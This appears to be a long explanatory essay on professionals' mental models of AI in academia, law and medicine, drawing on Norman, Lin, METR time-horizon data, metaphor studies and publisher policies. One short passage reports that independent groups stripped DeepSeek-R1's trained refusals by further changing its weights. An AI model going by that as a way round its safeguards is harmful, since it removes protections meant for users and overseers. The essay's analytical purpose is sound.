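# How Experts in Academia, Law and Medicine Picture AI, and How That Shapes Their Use of It and Their View of Its Risks

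## What a mental model of AI is, and how today's systems work

Doctors, lawyers and academics now work with products that run on language models. These are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. People who use the same product can have very different ideas of what it is. For example, one litigator might type in a few words, as she would into a search engine, and read the answer. A colleague at her firm might upload the entire case file, ask for a chronology and a list of contradictions between the witnesses, send the draft back twice with objections, and then have the system prepare the reply. She won't find out whether the product can do what he asks of it, and he may not notice if it leaves out a document.

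### Mental models, folk theories and frames

The two lawyers have different mental models of AI. A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system is and how it behaves. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman set out a notation that is still useful in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983). The system itself is t, the accurate account that engineers or teachers have of it is C(t), and the user's mental model is M(t). A researcher's model of the user's model is C(M(t)). People form M(t) by using the system, and it only has to work well enough for them. Norman observed that it is usually not technically correct. He found such models incomplete and unstable, since people forget the details of a system they have not used for a while. The models also lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. People use a mental model to predict what a system will do by "running" it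 in their heads, though Norman thought their ability to do this was severely limited.

His evidence came from watching people think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. Only one of the three types had to be cleared before each new problem, but his subjects cleared all of them, often several times in a row, because a single rule spared them the effort of remembering which was which. One woman wrote her partial results on paper because she was afraid of wiping the calculator's memory. These were informal observations with no control group, but such habits are easy to recognise in people who are learning a new kind of software. In a theoretical review, *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue that people bring two older models to AI, neither of which fits. One comes from conventional software, which either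 works or does not, and the other comes from human coworkers.

A folk theory is an informal explanation of a technology that guides how people act. One example is the belief that a chatbot cannot do sums because it only completes sentences. Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the manner of explaining, not the speaker's education. A researcher can know the technical account and still reason from the informal one.

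A frame is a shared schema of interpretation that people use to make sense of the world and to act. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) takes the term from sociology and traces debates about AI through newspapers, social media and interviews with AI professionals. One of these debates ranges from AI as a passive tool to AI as a humanlike "digital mind". The sentence "it's only autocomplete" can be a frame, a folk theory or part of a mental model. It is a frame when the press uses it as a slogan. It is a folk theory when a doctor uses it to explain a wrong answer, and it becomes part of her mental model when she concludes from it that the system will botch her next unusual case.

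Attitude and trust are different from a mental model. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, while trust is a willingness to rely on it. Researchers divide trust into a general disposition, a response to the situation and a result of experience. Most surveys of professionals measure attitude, trust or frequency of use, none of which shows what mental model a person holds. A physician might say "I don't trust it" because she thinks the program strings words together without looking anything up, or because she thinks it reasons well but cannot tell when it lacks a crucial fact. Adding a search function would give a physician with the first view a reason to change her mind, but would give one with the second view much less of a reason. Norman advised studying users' mental models directly, through experiment and observation.

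### How a current system works

Judging whether a professional's mental model of AI, M(t), is wrong requires a usable conceptual model of the system, C(t). Lin offers one based on four distinctions, in an essay that reports no new data.

The first separates the training objective from the deployed system. Developers begin with pretraining. They feed the program text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of

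−log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the actual token and p the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 costs about 3.0, so the procedure penalises confident misses heavily. Over a very large body of text the weights come to hold a compressed and imperfect record of how language continues in a given context, including a good deal of what the text was about.

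Developers then train the model further on worked examples of instructions and good responses, and after that use people's preferences between answers as a reward signal. Lin stresses that these steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics.

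Then a company builds the model into a product, with standing instructions, a user interface, safety filters, search and other tools. When the model outputs a request to a tool, such as a database query, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. The model responds to that result, perhaps with another request. A deployed system that pursues a goal through many rounds of this loop is called an agent. The model is still predicting the next token in each round, but the loop as a whole selects actions and reacts to their results.

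Lin collects measurements that show how much the tools added to a language model matter. Giving GPT-4 retrieved search results raised its factual accuracy on a test of current knowledge by 32.6 to 49.0 percent over the same model without them. GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The GPT-4 comparison is cleaner, since only the retrieval changed. Both comparisons involve models that are now old, but it is still true that a user learns little about a whole product from "it predicts the next word", which correctly describes the language model inside it.

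Lin next distinguishes the learned distribution from a single sample, a difference that matters for how people form their opinions of AI. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate rule picks one, with more or less randomness depending on the settings. The same question can therefore get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. The nonprofit evaluator METR gives an example on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from repeated runs of an agent based on GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who tries a task once cannot tell which group it belongs to.

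AI systems can draw on three kinds of memory. When a hospital doctor pastes a discharge letter into a chat, what the system learned about the disease in training is stored in its weights, which Lin calls parametric memory and which do not change during the chat. The letter enters contextual memory, the text the model is working from at that moment, and stays available only while it fits there. The product may also keep external memory in logs, user profiles or document stores, and can insert material from these into later conversations. Companies may reuse logs to train future models. The model therefore does not learn from each chat as it happens, but a record of the chat may remain afterwards. Patient confidentiality depends on where the particular product stores the letter, for how long, and who can read it.

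Lin's last distinction is between competence at tasks and agency in the full sense of having beliefs, desires and intentions. A system can summarise a judgment well even if nobody has settled whether it understands the judgment as a lawyer does. Lin is not entirely consistent on this point. He states flatly that current systems lack humanlike understanding and consciousness, but later says that his framework does not decide whether they genuinely understand or possess agency. The distinction holds either way, and it also helps avoid confusion over the word "agent", which in the AI industry means a product that acts in a loop. Such a product can delete a file or send an email to the wrong client whether or not it has intentions.

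### Three ways of being wrong

A mental model is deflated if it underestimates what the system can do, and inflated if it overestimates the system's ability or reliability. It is outdated if it fitted an earlier system but doesn't fit the current one, and an outdated model can be either deflated or inflated. A historian who never asks a chatbot about recent scholarship, because they remember it having no web access, has an outdated and deflated model. A lawyer who once saw a product search a case-law database, and who still relies on its citations after someone has switched the search off, has an outdated and inflated one.

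These errors distort people's judgments of both how useful AI is and how dangerous it is, though not always in the same direction. People with a deflated model don't use the system where it would have helped. This may partly explain why doctors with access to GPT-4 gained so little from it in a 2024 diagnosis trial that Lin cites, although GPT-4 did well alone. A deflated model can also lead people to expect blunders everywhere yet see no harm in connecting the system to email and patient records, because they assume a program that completes text can't take actions. Lin argues that treating models as mere parrots leads people to understate the risks of unreliability, scale and misuse.

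A mental model that overstates what an AI tool can do makes the tool seem more useful and its errors seem rarer than they are, so the user stops checking its output. But someone who thinks the tool has humanlike purposes may also fear that it will do things it can't. A survey question about "concern" would mix that fear with a well-founded worry about invented citations.

### How quickly ideas about AI age

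METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can manage. It pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t))),

where t is the time a human expert needs and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, and h is the agent's time horizon.

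In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in a year. (The two end points alone would imply about 4.2 months, but METR changed the tasks in between.) An academic who found a system inadequate for a long piece of analysis in the autumn of 2025 and has not tried one since is judging AI by a system with perhaps a tenth of the present horizon on tasks like METR's.

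Specialists have trouble keeping up too. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who then joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached around 12 hours, up from five, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". METR's November figure is close to her January number, although it is based on different tasks. Her case shows how unsettled expert expectations are from month to month, more than it shows a failed forecast. Published warnings also become outdated. Saßmannshausen and Wagener caution that rapid improvement makes fixed mental models obsolete, but their paper illustrates the limits of AI in mathematics with 2024 models that scored below 2 percent on a hard benchmark.

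The rate at which AI time horizons are growing is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

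The 27-hour figure is how long people take to do tasks that a system has a 50% chance of completing. It does not mean that the system can work unattended for 27 hours or be relied on to finish. The human times come from people new to the project, and an experienced colleague would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most professional work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, and expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The figures are good evidence that a year-old opinion of AI needs checking, but a lawyer or doctor can infer little from them about how well a system drafts a contract or reads a scan.

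### Why one person can err in both directions

Ability also varies between tasks that look alike, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. It also appears inside the companies that build the systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the performance of its own coding agents as uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model.

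METR's November update found a similar split between work that can be checked and work that takes judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. The training described above partly explains the split. Developers can reward a model millions of times for code that passes a test, but they have no such test for whether a research question is well chosen or whether advice to settle a case is wise.

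People are poorly prepared for this because human abilities tend to be correlated. A junior colleague who writes a subtle memorandum on a point of law can normally be trusted to copy a citation correctly, and one who gets citations wrong is unlikely to write such a memorandum. Neither inference holds for a language model, whose wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. The litigator who uses her product as a search box may be making both mistakes in one morning. She prepares the chronology herself, though the system might well have handled it, and she takes from the system a case reference that it produced from its weights alone, with the search function off.

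## The main ideas professionals hold about language models

Professionals think of language models as search engines, junior colleagues, autocomplete, minds, or agents that act by themselves. A litigator might type a few words into her firm's product, as she would into a search engine, while a colleague gives it a whole case file, as he would a junior lawyer. One person can hold several of these ideas. A physician might call a chatbot autocomplete in a committee meeting and later ask it whether it is sure of its answer, as if it had a mind.

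Some of these ideas began as careful analogies. Lin points out that "stochastic parrot" and "blurry JPEG" each had a limited purpose, and that they became folk theories when people used them as complete accounts of the technology. Other people have hardly any theory of the technology. Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026), in *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected concept maps from 64 undergraduates on a technology ethics course. The students mostly knew the names of tools and what people use them for, but showed little grasp of how the systems work or when to use them. Some professionals, too, probably use a product out of habit without having formed an idea of what it is.

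### Autocomplete, or the "stochastic parrot"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning. They argued that language pairs forms with meanings, but the training text contains only the forms. Readers supply the meaning, because they understand a sentence by imagining a writer with beliefs and intentions, even when nobody wrote it.

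That argument is one part of a long critique of building ever larger models. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects to the energy and money these models consume, to research effort spent on beating language tests, and to datasets too big for anyone to document. It questions whose language the models learn. The developers of GPT-2 gathered its training text by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. The paper also warns of harm from fluent text that has no accountable author. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". People who now dismiss a chatbot as "just a parrot" share the paper's low estimate of its ability but often leave out the warning about harm.

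The technical core of the idea is true, and it appears in legal literature. *Legal Ethics of AI Snake Oil*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review* of a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, relays their explanation that developers train chatbots simply to predict the next word. Knowing this evidently doesn't determine how useful someone will find chatbots, since Narayanan and Kapoor use them enthusiastically and believe most knowledge workers can benefit from them.

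Between 2023 and 2026 the description of pretraining stayed accurate, but the conclusion people usually draw from it, that a model can only repeat familiar wording, became less accurate. Bender, Gebru and colleagues were writing about GPT-3 and its predecessors, before developers had added most of the later training and tools. Someone who draws that conclusion about a current product will not try it on anything unusual. Lin cites Georgiev and colleagues, who applied AlphaEvolve, a search system guided by a language model, to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions on most of them and improved on several. The search procedure around the model made this possible by scoring each candidate and keeping the good ones.

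In 2024, philosophers took up a label related to "parrot" but ruder, "bullshit". They used it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. On this view, a chatbot produces correct and false answers by the same process, so the manner of an answer doesn't show whether it is true, which is a good reason to check it. This view fits a bare language model better than a product that retrieves a court judgment and quotes from it, although such a product can still misquote.

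### Search engine or database

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) gives a well-known explanation of why a chatbot is not a search engine. He begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan showed three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy, though sharp and readable, gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one version of regions that looked alike and reused it. Chiang suggests that a language model compresses the web in a similar way. It discards most of the text, keeps statistical regularities, and fills the gaps with plausible material. In his account, hallucinations result from this gap-filling.

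*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, replied to the comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG by proposing a different kind of compression. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints exactly a given string. ChatGPT is not meant to reproduce a string exactly, so the post treats all human writing as one random example of what people could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the chatbot adds randomness back to make another example. If the JPEG comparison were right, a legal case invented by a chatbot would be a distorted copy of a real one, which a lawyer could hope to track down. If the juice comparison is closer to the truth, the chatbot has produced a new case that resembles real ones, and there may be no original.

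In early 2023, ChatGPT answered from its weights without searching, so a lawyer who took it for a search engine was wrong about how it worked. Many products now do search, which makes the search-engine idea partly true. *A 2026 Mental Model for Generative AI in Legal Practice*, from the law firm Stites & Harbison, describes systems that fetch passages from Westlaw, Lexis or a firm's own files and place them in the model's context before it drafts. But the system still writes the answer, and the answer's quality depends on what the collection contains, how well the index works and whether the system reproduces quotations exactly. Someone who sees it only as a search engine will trust its citations too much and rarely think to give it a set of documents to analyze.

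Chiang also said his analogy would no longer hold if models produced text good enough to train new models. Developers now train models on solutions that models wrote, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers first. His arithmetic example is also out of date, because GPT-3 got only about ten percent of sums with five-digit numbers right, whereas a 2026 legal product can pass a damages calculation to a program that computes it.

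### Assistant or junior colleague

Companies built this idea into their products. Lin attributes the familiar "assistant voice" partly to cautious standing instructions and settings that favour predictable wording. The idea also fits the rules of lawyers' professional bodies. According to Lawson's summary in *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 places a lawyer's use of AI under the rules on supervision, as well as those on competence, confidentiality and candour to courts.

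A professional who thinks of the system as a junior colleague will explain the background, attach the documents, ask for a draft and then correct it. This is a sound way to work with current products, and it suits them much better than it suited the chatbots of early 2023, which could take in only a few thousand words at a time and had no access to the relevant files.

Comparing an AI system to a trainee is misleading in several ways. A trainee who learns that a partner dislikes a certain clause will remember it later in the week, but an AI system will have that information only if the product has stored it. A trainee also owes the client a duty of confidentiality, whereas Stites & Harbison warn that a personal AI subscription at around $20 a month typically gives no protection for what a lawyer types in, and may allow the vendor to train on it. Supervisors look for a trainee's mistakes where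 the writing is hesitant or clumsy, but an AI system's errors are as fluent as the rest of its prose.

### Mind

A product that answers in the first person encourages people to treat it as a person. Lin finds the same tendency among researchers, who have written of "superhuman reasoners" and "proto-agents". This view reflects abilities that the parrot comparison leaves out, since current models apply what they have learned to new cases, pick up a task from examples in the prompt and reason through several steps. Lin calls this functional understanding and distinguishes it from embodied, experiential understanding.

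These abilities grew a great deal between 2023 and 2026, which makes it more tempting to think of a model as a mind but doesn't settle whether it experiences anything. The practical problem is what people then infer about its character. A doctor who thinks she is talking to a mind may ask whether it is certain and take the reply as a sincere report. She may believe it wishes her patient well, or worry that it resents her, when she needs to find out what information it had.

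The best measurements of such ideas come from the general public. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like…" and to give a reason. They gathered 11,790 valid answers in twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted about nine in ten of them into 20 dominant metaphors, such as tool, brain, god and thief. To score human-likeness they used a language model to compare two probabilities:

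A = log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)).

The program scores the sentence "AI is a teacher" by comparing the probabilities of "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with that of "It is a teacher". A score above zero means the sentence describes AI as more like a person than a thing. The researchers found that human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent over the period.

The metaphors and scores together accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 percent of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. Cheng and colleagues call this strong prediction, but about four fifths of the variation remains unexplained. It is also unclear from the data whether metaphors shape trust or trusting people choose more favorable metaphors. The pronoun method has a weakness too, because a respondent who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that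 it explains things. The sample came from the general public, so a radiologist's metaphors could be quite different. Still, as a benchmark for professionals, the results suggest that a person's idea of AI only partly predicts their trust in it.

### Autonomous agent

A doctor or lawyer who thought of ChatGPT as an agent in early 2023 was mistaken. Researchers were already experimenting with models that called tools, but the ordinary chat product only returned text, and a person had to carry out any further steps. By 2026, "agent" is an accurate description of some products. Stites & Harbison describe systems that open a browser, pull filings from a court portal, fill in forms and save documents to the right client folder. They list erroneous filings and unintended disclosures among the risks, and report that many legal teams avoid browser automation or use it only in test environments.

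Whether the idea is true therefore depends on the product's tools and permissions, which can differ completely between two products with almost identical chat windows. The firm advises looking separately at the underlying model, the tools and data it can reach, and the application people use it through. Users who think of the system as an agent will at least ask what it can access or change, which those who think of it as autocomplete may never do. People exaggerate the idea when they take it to mean that the system can finish a long job unattended, or that it has purposes of its own even when it has no tools.

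### The case for the deflationary ideas

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that language models are agents in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one incomplete but useful number, and a language model similarly condenses what people have written. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's outputs. A follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

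On this view, models should do best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in rare or new ones, so a doctor should expect more help with a textbook pneumonia than with a disease that few people have described. The technology could still do harm. Farrell and colleagues think the comparison with print and bureaucracy, which transformed societies, suggests that AI could have a greater impact. They recall that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the crash of 2008. A hospital that relied on AI summaries could similarly miss whatever the summaries leave out.

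The contrast with agents is the weaker half of their case. They say intelligent agents can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design novel goals. In March 2025 they judged every AI system very far from these human capacities. Since then, products that operate a browser and try another approach when a step fails have narrowed the gap in acting and revising, at least within software, although people still set their tasks. These products don't weaken the other half of the case, that a model's ability rests on an enormous store of human work.

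Some legal scholars argue for restraint in using language models because of how the models work. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that developers optimise these systems to predict tokens rather than to reason about law, so the systems fabricate authorities, which hide how an answer came about. In her account, their fluent, humanlike output then encourages lawyers and judges to defer to it. Human review becomes a formality, and so do the guarantees of explanation and oversight in European data protection law and the EU's AI Act. She gives the example of a federal judge in New Jersey who in July 2025 withdrew an opinion containing fabricated quotations.

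Lin's objection that the training objective doesn't determine what a whole product can do could apply to the first two steps. Her grasp of the technology is also uneven. She describes GPT-4's training text as exceeding a trillion parameters, but parameters are the model's internal numbers, not a measure of text. The last two steps still hold without the first two. Deference can turn human review into a formality even when fabrications are rare, and perhaps more easily then, because reviewers seldom find anything wrong.

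### Six misconceptions, and the rules of three publishers

Lin sorts the slogans into six misconceptions. Each has a true core, and each leads to a characteristic mistake.

| Misconception | True core | Resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete or parrots | Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token | People dismiss what the whole system can do with tools |
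| They give the average of the internet | They learn a distribution over possible continuations | People think bland output is inevitable, when it often reflects product settings |
| They just memorise their training data | They compress it, and sometimes repeat passages word for word | People treat all output as copied, and overlook both real recombination and the specific cases where private text leaks |
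| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed, the context is limited, and products may add storage | People believe the model learns from chats, or build systems as if it kept no record |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | That training changes the same weights that hold knowledge | People assume they can undo it at no cost, and miss the values it builds in |
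| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks well without a humanlike mind | People credit them with beliefs and rights, or wave their abilities away |

The "average" misconception has some support. Lin cites Doshi and Hauser, who found that stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more alike. He counters with a test by Skarlinski and colleagues that used questions about scientific literature. Their system, PaperQA2, which retrieves and synthesises whole papers, reached 85.2 percent precision, while PhD-level experts with internet access and up to a week for each set of questions reached 73.8 percent. An average of the internet would not be expected to beat those experts.

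He illustrates the "filter" misconception with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Its refusals on politically sensitive topics come partly from filters on the company's servers and partly from training that altered the weights, so removing the filters would not remove all the refusals. Independent groups removed many of them by changing the weights further, while keeping most of the model's ability.

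Lin then applies the scheme to rules for authors at SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), as they stood on 1 April 2026. APS warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin classes this as the autocomplete idea because it contrasts language with science regardless of which tools the author used or how she checked the output against primary sources. SAGE and APS also warn that some models have no information from after a certain date. Lin files this under "average of the internet", but it fits poorly there. The warning is simply outdated, since it was fair about ChatGPT in early 2023 but is misleading about a product that searches current journals.

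Both publishers caution that a model may reproduce substantial passages from existing sources. Lin agrees that this is a risk but thinks uncredited paraphrase, or a borrowed line of argument, is more common, and an author who looks only for copied sentences will miss it. The APA tells authors that the organisation running an AI system will likely have access to what they enter. Lin objects that this ignores large differences between products in their rules on storage. He is right, though the APA's sentence is hedged and is sensible advice for someone with a consumer account. SAGE and APS also assert that these systems cannot "replicate human creative and critical thinking", which is a large claim about minds to put in an author guideline. Lin would rather they name the task and ask how reliably the system performs it. None of the three sets of rules contains the filter misconception.

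Better descriptions of AI might not change authors' behavior much. Lin cites He and Bu, who found that about 70 percent of journals had adopted AI policies, but AI-assisted writing kept rising, with no detectable difference between journals with policies and those without. Few authors disclosed that they had used AI.

### When a wrong idea produces safe habits

Lin accepts that the publishers are right to demand disclosure, verified citations and confidentiality, even where he disagrees with their reasons. Donald Norman described a similar, earlier case in which calculator users pressed "clear" on machines that did not need it. This did no harm because pressing a button takes almost no effort.

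The point can be made exact. Suppose a lawyer puts the chance that a citation is false at p, that checking it costs c, and that filing a false one costs L. She should check whenever

pL > c, that is, whenever p > c/L.

If a check takes five minutes and a false citation in a filing leads to 100 hours of hearings, apologies and lost work, then c/L is 1/1200. A lawyer who believes that a third of chatbots' citations are fabricated and a colleague who believes that one in a hundred are should both check every citation, because both estimates are well above 1/1200. This holds even though the first lawyer may be badly wrong about the technology.

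The difference in belief does matter when checking takes a long time. For example, a background summary of medical research might take two hours to verify, while an undetected error might waste about 20. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above one in ten, and the two beliefs fall on either side of that threshold. The pessimist verifies everything, finds that she has saved no time and gives up on the tool, while her colleague uses it. If she is wrong about the error rate, she loses time the tool could have saved her, which did not happen with citations.

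A wrong idea can also lead people to check the wrong things. A lawyer who expects invented material will look up each case, but may not ask whether a real case supports the sentence it follows, or which document is missing from a chronology. The habit also won't make her review what an agent has permission to send. She may even stop checking, because fifty correct citations in a row could persuade her that this product is different. A lawyer who checks because errors are rare but serious would have no reason to stop after the same fifty citations.

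### Susskind on why professions misjudge AI

Richard Susskind, who has written about law and technology since the 1980s, blames the misjudgment on an assumption he once made himself, that no machine could do what an expert could not explain. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) traces the assumption to the "expert systems" of that period. Developers asked an expert to explain how he solved a problem and turned the explanation into rules. Susskind helped to build one of these systems with Phillip Capper, the leading expert on a British statute about time limits for legal claims. A chess champion like Garry Kasparov would attribute his moves to intuition, so it seemed that no computer would beat him. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997 by considering up to 330 million moves a second, where a great player might explore about a hundred in a turn.

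Susskind and his son Daniel use the term "AI Fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. They argue that professionals commit it when they say that their work needs judgment and that a machine cannot have judgment. The better question is whether a machine could solve, in some other way, the problem for which people want judgment. Lawson reports that Susskind develops this idea in his 2025 book by contrasting "process-thinkers", who care how a system works, with "outcome-thinkers", who care about what it delivers. Lawson adds that lawyers, who are trained to analyse process, may be predisposed to dismiss AI because its logic is unfamiliar.

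Susskind describes a second pattern, which he calls "not-us thinking". Doctors readily see what AI could do in law and accounting but resist it in health care, while lawyers see its promise in auditing and journalism but argue that law is special. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he says that he and Daniel noticed this in all eight professions they examined for their 2015 book. He also admits to some of this himself, having written his latest book without AI because using it felt like cheating, an attitude very similar to one he criticises in lawyers.

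His evidence is stronger on what machines can do than on what professionals believe. Susskind and Susskind draw on hundreds of case studies. Their 2018 paper mentions a system at J. P. Morgan that scans loan agreements and another that predicts US Supreme Court decisions as accurately as leading scholars, from case data, without understanding law. These examples and Deep Blue show that machines can reach expert results by other means, but not how many professionals believe otherwise or whether that belief keeps anyone from using AI. His evidence for "not-us thinking" is what the two of them observed. According to the ABA Journal's *The New Normal*, the work on other professions grew partly out of comments from people who had heard his lectures, and those people are not a random sample.

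The pattern also has more than one possible cause. If each of eight professions thinks it is the least exposed to AI, at most one can be right, but the rest may be misjudging other professions rather than their own. A doctor knows the awkward exceptions in her own work but only the outline of an accountant's, so she may judge medicine fairly and underestimate how hard accounting is to automate. Professionals could also give the same answers to protect their income, even if they held no mistaken idea.

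Experts also disagree about process. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues for restraint because litigants are entitled to reasons. Susskind replies that the reasons judges give are often not the ones that moved them, and that people who cannot afford a lawyer would benefit from a system that is merely better than nothing. His argument is strongest where someone can measure outcomes. It can take years to find out whether a contract was well drafted, and until then the client has to judge it mostly by how the lawyer went about the work.

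### What each idea would lead one to expect

The entries below are hypotheses about the mistakes each idea is likely to cause. Surveys, interviews and experiments with professionals could contradict any of them, and a person who holds two ideas at once may avoid the mistakes of both.

| Idea | Fit in early 2023 | Fit in late 2026 | Likely error of use | Likely error about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
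| Autocomplete or parrot | Right about pretraining, too low on ability | Still right about pretraining, far too low for products with tools | Never tries long or unusual tasks | Expects blunders everywhere, but sees no harm in giving the system access to email and records |
| Search engine or database | Wrong about ChatGPT, which answered from its weights | Partly right when search is on | Types keywords, never hands over a file, and trusts citations unread | Worries about poor sources and overlooks invented or misdescribed ones |
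| Assistant or junior colleague | Loose | Closer for drafting and longer tasks, wrong about memory and evenness of skill | Checks the hard parts and skips the routine ones | Assumes that the system learns from correction and keeps confidences |
| Mind | Wrong about stable beliefs, too high on ability | Closer on ability, unsettled on experience | Asks the system whether it is sure and accepts the reply | Fears malice or relies on good will, and neglects what information the system had |
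| Autonomous agent | Wrong about ordinary chat products | Right about products with tools and permissions | Leaves long jobs unattended | Watches permissions well, but may fear a chat window that can do nothing except write |

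## What surveys and usage records show

Researchers' use of AI rose between 2024 and 2025 while their opinion of it fell. According to Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025), a press release on the academic publisher's second ExplanAItions survey, 84 percent of researchers were using AI tools in August 2025, up from 57 percent in 2024. In 2024 researchers thought AI already outperformed humans on more than half of the uses that Wiley listed, but in 2025 they thought so for less than a third. This suggests that researchers do not use AI only for work at which they think it can outdo them.

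Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers around the world in 2025 and compared their answers with answers from April and August 2024. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added records of how scientists use their products. All of this evidence concerns research, including medical research, so it does not show how many doctors use AI with their patients or how many lawyers and judges use it in their cases.

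### More use, but a lower opinion

The share that fell from over half to under a third is a share of tasks, not of researchers. Wiley's release does not explain how the company combined individual answers, and under some methods a small change in opinion could produce a large fall. For example, if Wiley counted a task whenever most respondents thought AI was better at it, and support for AI on ten tasks slipped from 52 to 48 percent, all ten would drop out of the count.

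Jay Flynn, who runs Wiley's research and learning business, said that surging use had caused researchers to "recalibrate expectations dramatically". But Wiley asked only for opinions, and calibration also depends on how often AI really was better. Let T₁ and T₂ be the true shares of the listed tasks on which AI beat humans in 2024 and 2025, and round the researchers' estimates to 0.5 and 0.3. Their opinion moved closer to the truth if

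|0.3 − T₂| < |0.5 − T₁|.

AI did not get worse over that year, so T₂ is at least as large as T₁, and the condition reduces to T₁ + T₂ < 0.8. Researchers therefore became better calibrated if the share of tasks on which AI actually beat humans averaged less than 40 percent over the two years. For example, a rise in the true share from 20 to 30 percent would mean they corrected a large overestimate, while a rise from 35 to 60 percent would mean they replaced a modest overestimate with a bigger underestimate.

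The first case seems more likely for 2025. METR's time horizons were still short in early 2025, so the 2024 estimate of more than half was probably too high. The 2025 estimate may be too low by now, because time horizons have grown so much since then. A researcher who settled on 30 percent in August 2025 and never returned to the question probably has an outdated picture of AI, even if it was well calibrated at the time.

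The two samples are not a panel, so the fall may reflect more sceptical respondents in 2025 rather than individuals changing their minds. Even if the 2025 sample had a smaller share of corporate researchers, that could not explain the whole fall. Corporate researchers had a much higher opinion of AI than the average respondent in 2025, but they put it ahead of humans on only 50 percent of uses, which is slightly below the 2024 result.

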